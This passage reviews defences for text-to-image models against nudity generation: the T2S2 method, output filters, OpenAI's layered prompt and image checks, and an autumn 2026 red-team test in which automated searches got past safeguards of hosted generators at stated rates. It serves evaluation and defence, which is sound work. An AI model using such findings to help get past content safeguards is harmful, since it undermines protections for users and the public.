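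Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, use the estimate both to detect unsafe content and to correct it. At each of the first ten steps of a 28-step run, their method, T2S2, decodes the clean estimate and converts the picture into a CLIP vector. It then compares this vector with the CLIP vectors of forbidden descriptions, using the loss

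L = Σ_k max(0, similarity to description k − 0.19)

A similarity of 0.23 gives a loss of 0.04, while a similarity of 0.19 or lower gives a loss of zero and does not change the run. For nudity, the list of forbidden descriptions contains only the word "nudity".

When the loss first rises above zero, T2S2 pauses the run and adjusts the text embedding in small steps to reduce the loss. It then restarts the run from the same starting noise with the new embedding, and repeats the procedure if the loss rises above zero again. The model's weights stay the same. The change to the embedding must be the product of two smaller tables of numbers, and in the researchers' tests this restriction preserved the pictures better than changing the embedding freely.

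The "medium" setting allows three rounds of up to three adjustments each, and the "high" setting allows five rounds of up to five. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a separate detector found exposed body parts. P4D, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are collections of adversarial prompts.

| Model and defence | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, none | 9.7 | 72.8 | 62.0 | 48.4 |
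| SLD, maximum | 5.3 | 65.7 | 36.7 | 43.8 |
| SAFREE | 9.6 | 54.4 | 25.3 | 28.4 |
| T2S2, medium | 4.1 | 19.7 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| T2S2, high | 3.2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 6.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, none | 5.9 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 23.0 |
| SAFREE | 2.8 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 11.9 |
| T2S2, high | 2.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

The improvements on the adversarial prompts are large, and they carry over to a transformer. On I2P with the newer model, T2S2 is hardly better than SAFREE. The detector also counted bare feet, bellies and armpits, so the percentages are not rates of explicit images.

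It is harder to tell how much T2S2 damages ordinary pictures. Sakurai and colleagues report a Fréchet distance of 12.9 for T2S2 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the high setting, against 42.8 for SAFREE and 44.2 for ESD. But the other studies that measured ESD at its usual strength found a distance between about 15 and 19, so they must have measured it differently, and the size of T2S2's advantage is doubtful.

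The extra time is spent mainly on unsafe requests. As the limit on adjustments rose from its smallest to its largest setting, the median time per picture on P4D increased from 1.9 to 7.1 seconds, while harmless prompts took 1.8 to 1.9 seconds throughout.

T2S2 can miss small details because it checks the image before they are settled. Its last check is at the tenth of 28 steps, where ᾱ on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is only about 0.1. At that level, the small detail in the earlier table was still an almost even blend, so T2S2 also needs a filter on the finished image.

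The method also worked less well with longer lists of forbidden descriptions. With only nudity on the list, the detector flagged 23 per cent of P4D pictures in this test. Adding two cartoon characters and Picasso's style raised that to 34 per cent, and the Fréchet distance on ordinary prompts worsened from 13.0 to 27.2. Most of the decline came from adding Picasso's style. The researchers suggest that the requirements conflict, since each new description leaves fewer acceptable embeddings. They also acknowledge that CLIP's output can be ambiguous, so the method can miss indirect requests or remove harmless content.

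### Filters on finished pictures

The safety checker released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 works much like T2S2's detector, but only on the finished image. It compares the image's CLIP vector with a short, fixed list of vectors for unwanted concepts. The checker failed on harmful combinations of concepts, which showed that such a short list can't cover much.

Newer filters use models that can describe a picture and reason about it. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) aligned a fairly small model (3 billion parameters) with people's explanations of why particular images were risky. The model reached 91.8 per cent accuracy on risky images, though this doesn't measure how often it would block harmless ones. Larger models are not reliably better. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini misjudged between 4.1 and 36 per cent of the nude and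 sexual images in a large synthetic collection.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes how separate checks work together. Text classifiers can refuse a request before generation. A model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies then checks any text and images going into the generator and the picture that comes out. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images, had an automatic grader judge each picture ten times, and counted how many of the violating pictures each check would have stopped.

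| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share the prompt check detected | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share the image check detected | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share at least one check detected | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Pictures both checks missed | 27 | 58 |

The two checks make largely independent errors. If the errors were fully independent, about 20 pictures would get past both checks in standard mode and 56 in thinking mode, close to the actual 27 and 58. This is a good reason to keep the prompt check even though the image check is more accurate.

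In thinking mode, the model reasons about a request before drawing and turns many unsafe requests into safe ones, so it produced far fewer forbidden pictures. Those that remained were harder to detect, perhaps because the obvious cases were already gone. Forbidden pictures that both checks missed therefore made up about the same share of all pictures in the two modes, at 0.9 and 0.8 per cent.

OpenAI made these measurements itself, using its own prompts. The table omits any forbidden picture that the grader failed to recognize, so the true number of misses could be higher. The card also gives no false-alarm rate for these checks.

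### Hosted systems tested in autumn 2026

Outside tests of hosted systems usually measure the generator and all its filters together. White Circle, an AI security company, published such a test in September 2026. It used an automated search for strategies that get past the safeguards against nudity, and later extended the test to newer models. EURweb reported the results:

| System | Successful attempts |
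|---|---|
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 13.3% |
| OpenAI GPT-Image-2 | 3.3% |
| OpenAI GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 7.8% |
| Google Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% |
| Google Nano Banana 2.1 | 20.7% |

For both companies, the newer system failed more than twice as often as its predecessor. OpenAI's newer model still failed less often than the much older DALL·E 3, so the company's models have not steadily worsened. The 13 per cent failure rate that some news reports gave for OpenAI's generators in general matches only DALL·E 3.

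An attempt counted as successful if at least one of three images broke the nudity rules. White Circle judged this by criteria calibrated against human reviewers. The share of images that broke the rules is therefore lower than the rate in the table, unless all three images broke them in every successful attempt. For Nano Banana 2.1, that share could be anywhere from 6.9 to 20.7 per cent. These figures don't estimate how often an ordinary user would see a nude image.

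The comparison between OpenAI's models is slightly uneven. According to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*, Flare is built for speed, while another version, Sunburst, prioritizes precision. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November, so the results may already be out of date.

White Circle hasn't established why the newer systems did worse. According to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, the company suspects either that more capable models are better at following unusual instructions, or that developers put more effort into capabilities than into safeguards. The first explanation is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that models that follow prompts better also generate more harmful combinations. But a weaker filter could produce the same figures even if the generator hadn't changed.

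The results can't show whether denoising contributed, because OpenAI and Google haven't disclosed the full designs of these systems, which may not be purely diffusion models. If OpenAI ran the same test on each new version, separate figures for the generator and each filter, like those it published in April, would show which part had become weaker.

Results from different testers are not comparable either. On the T2ISafety benchmark, XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* rated 52 per cent of the results from Google's Nano Banana Pro as safe, and 40 per cent of those from Seedream 4.5. According to Infobae, Dmitrii Kharlapenko, a research engineer at White Circle, said there are no agreed minimum standards for measuring such weaknesses in image generators. White Circle, a security company, wants governments to require independent testing and might benefit from such a rule, but OpenAI and Google have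 at least as much at stake when they test their own models.
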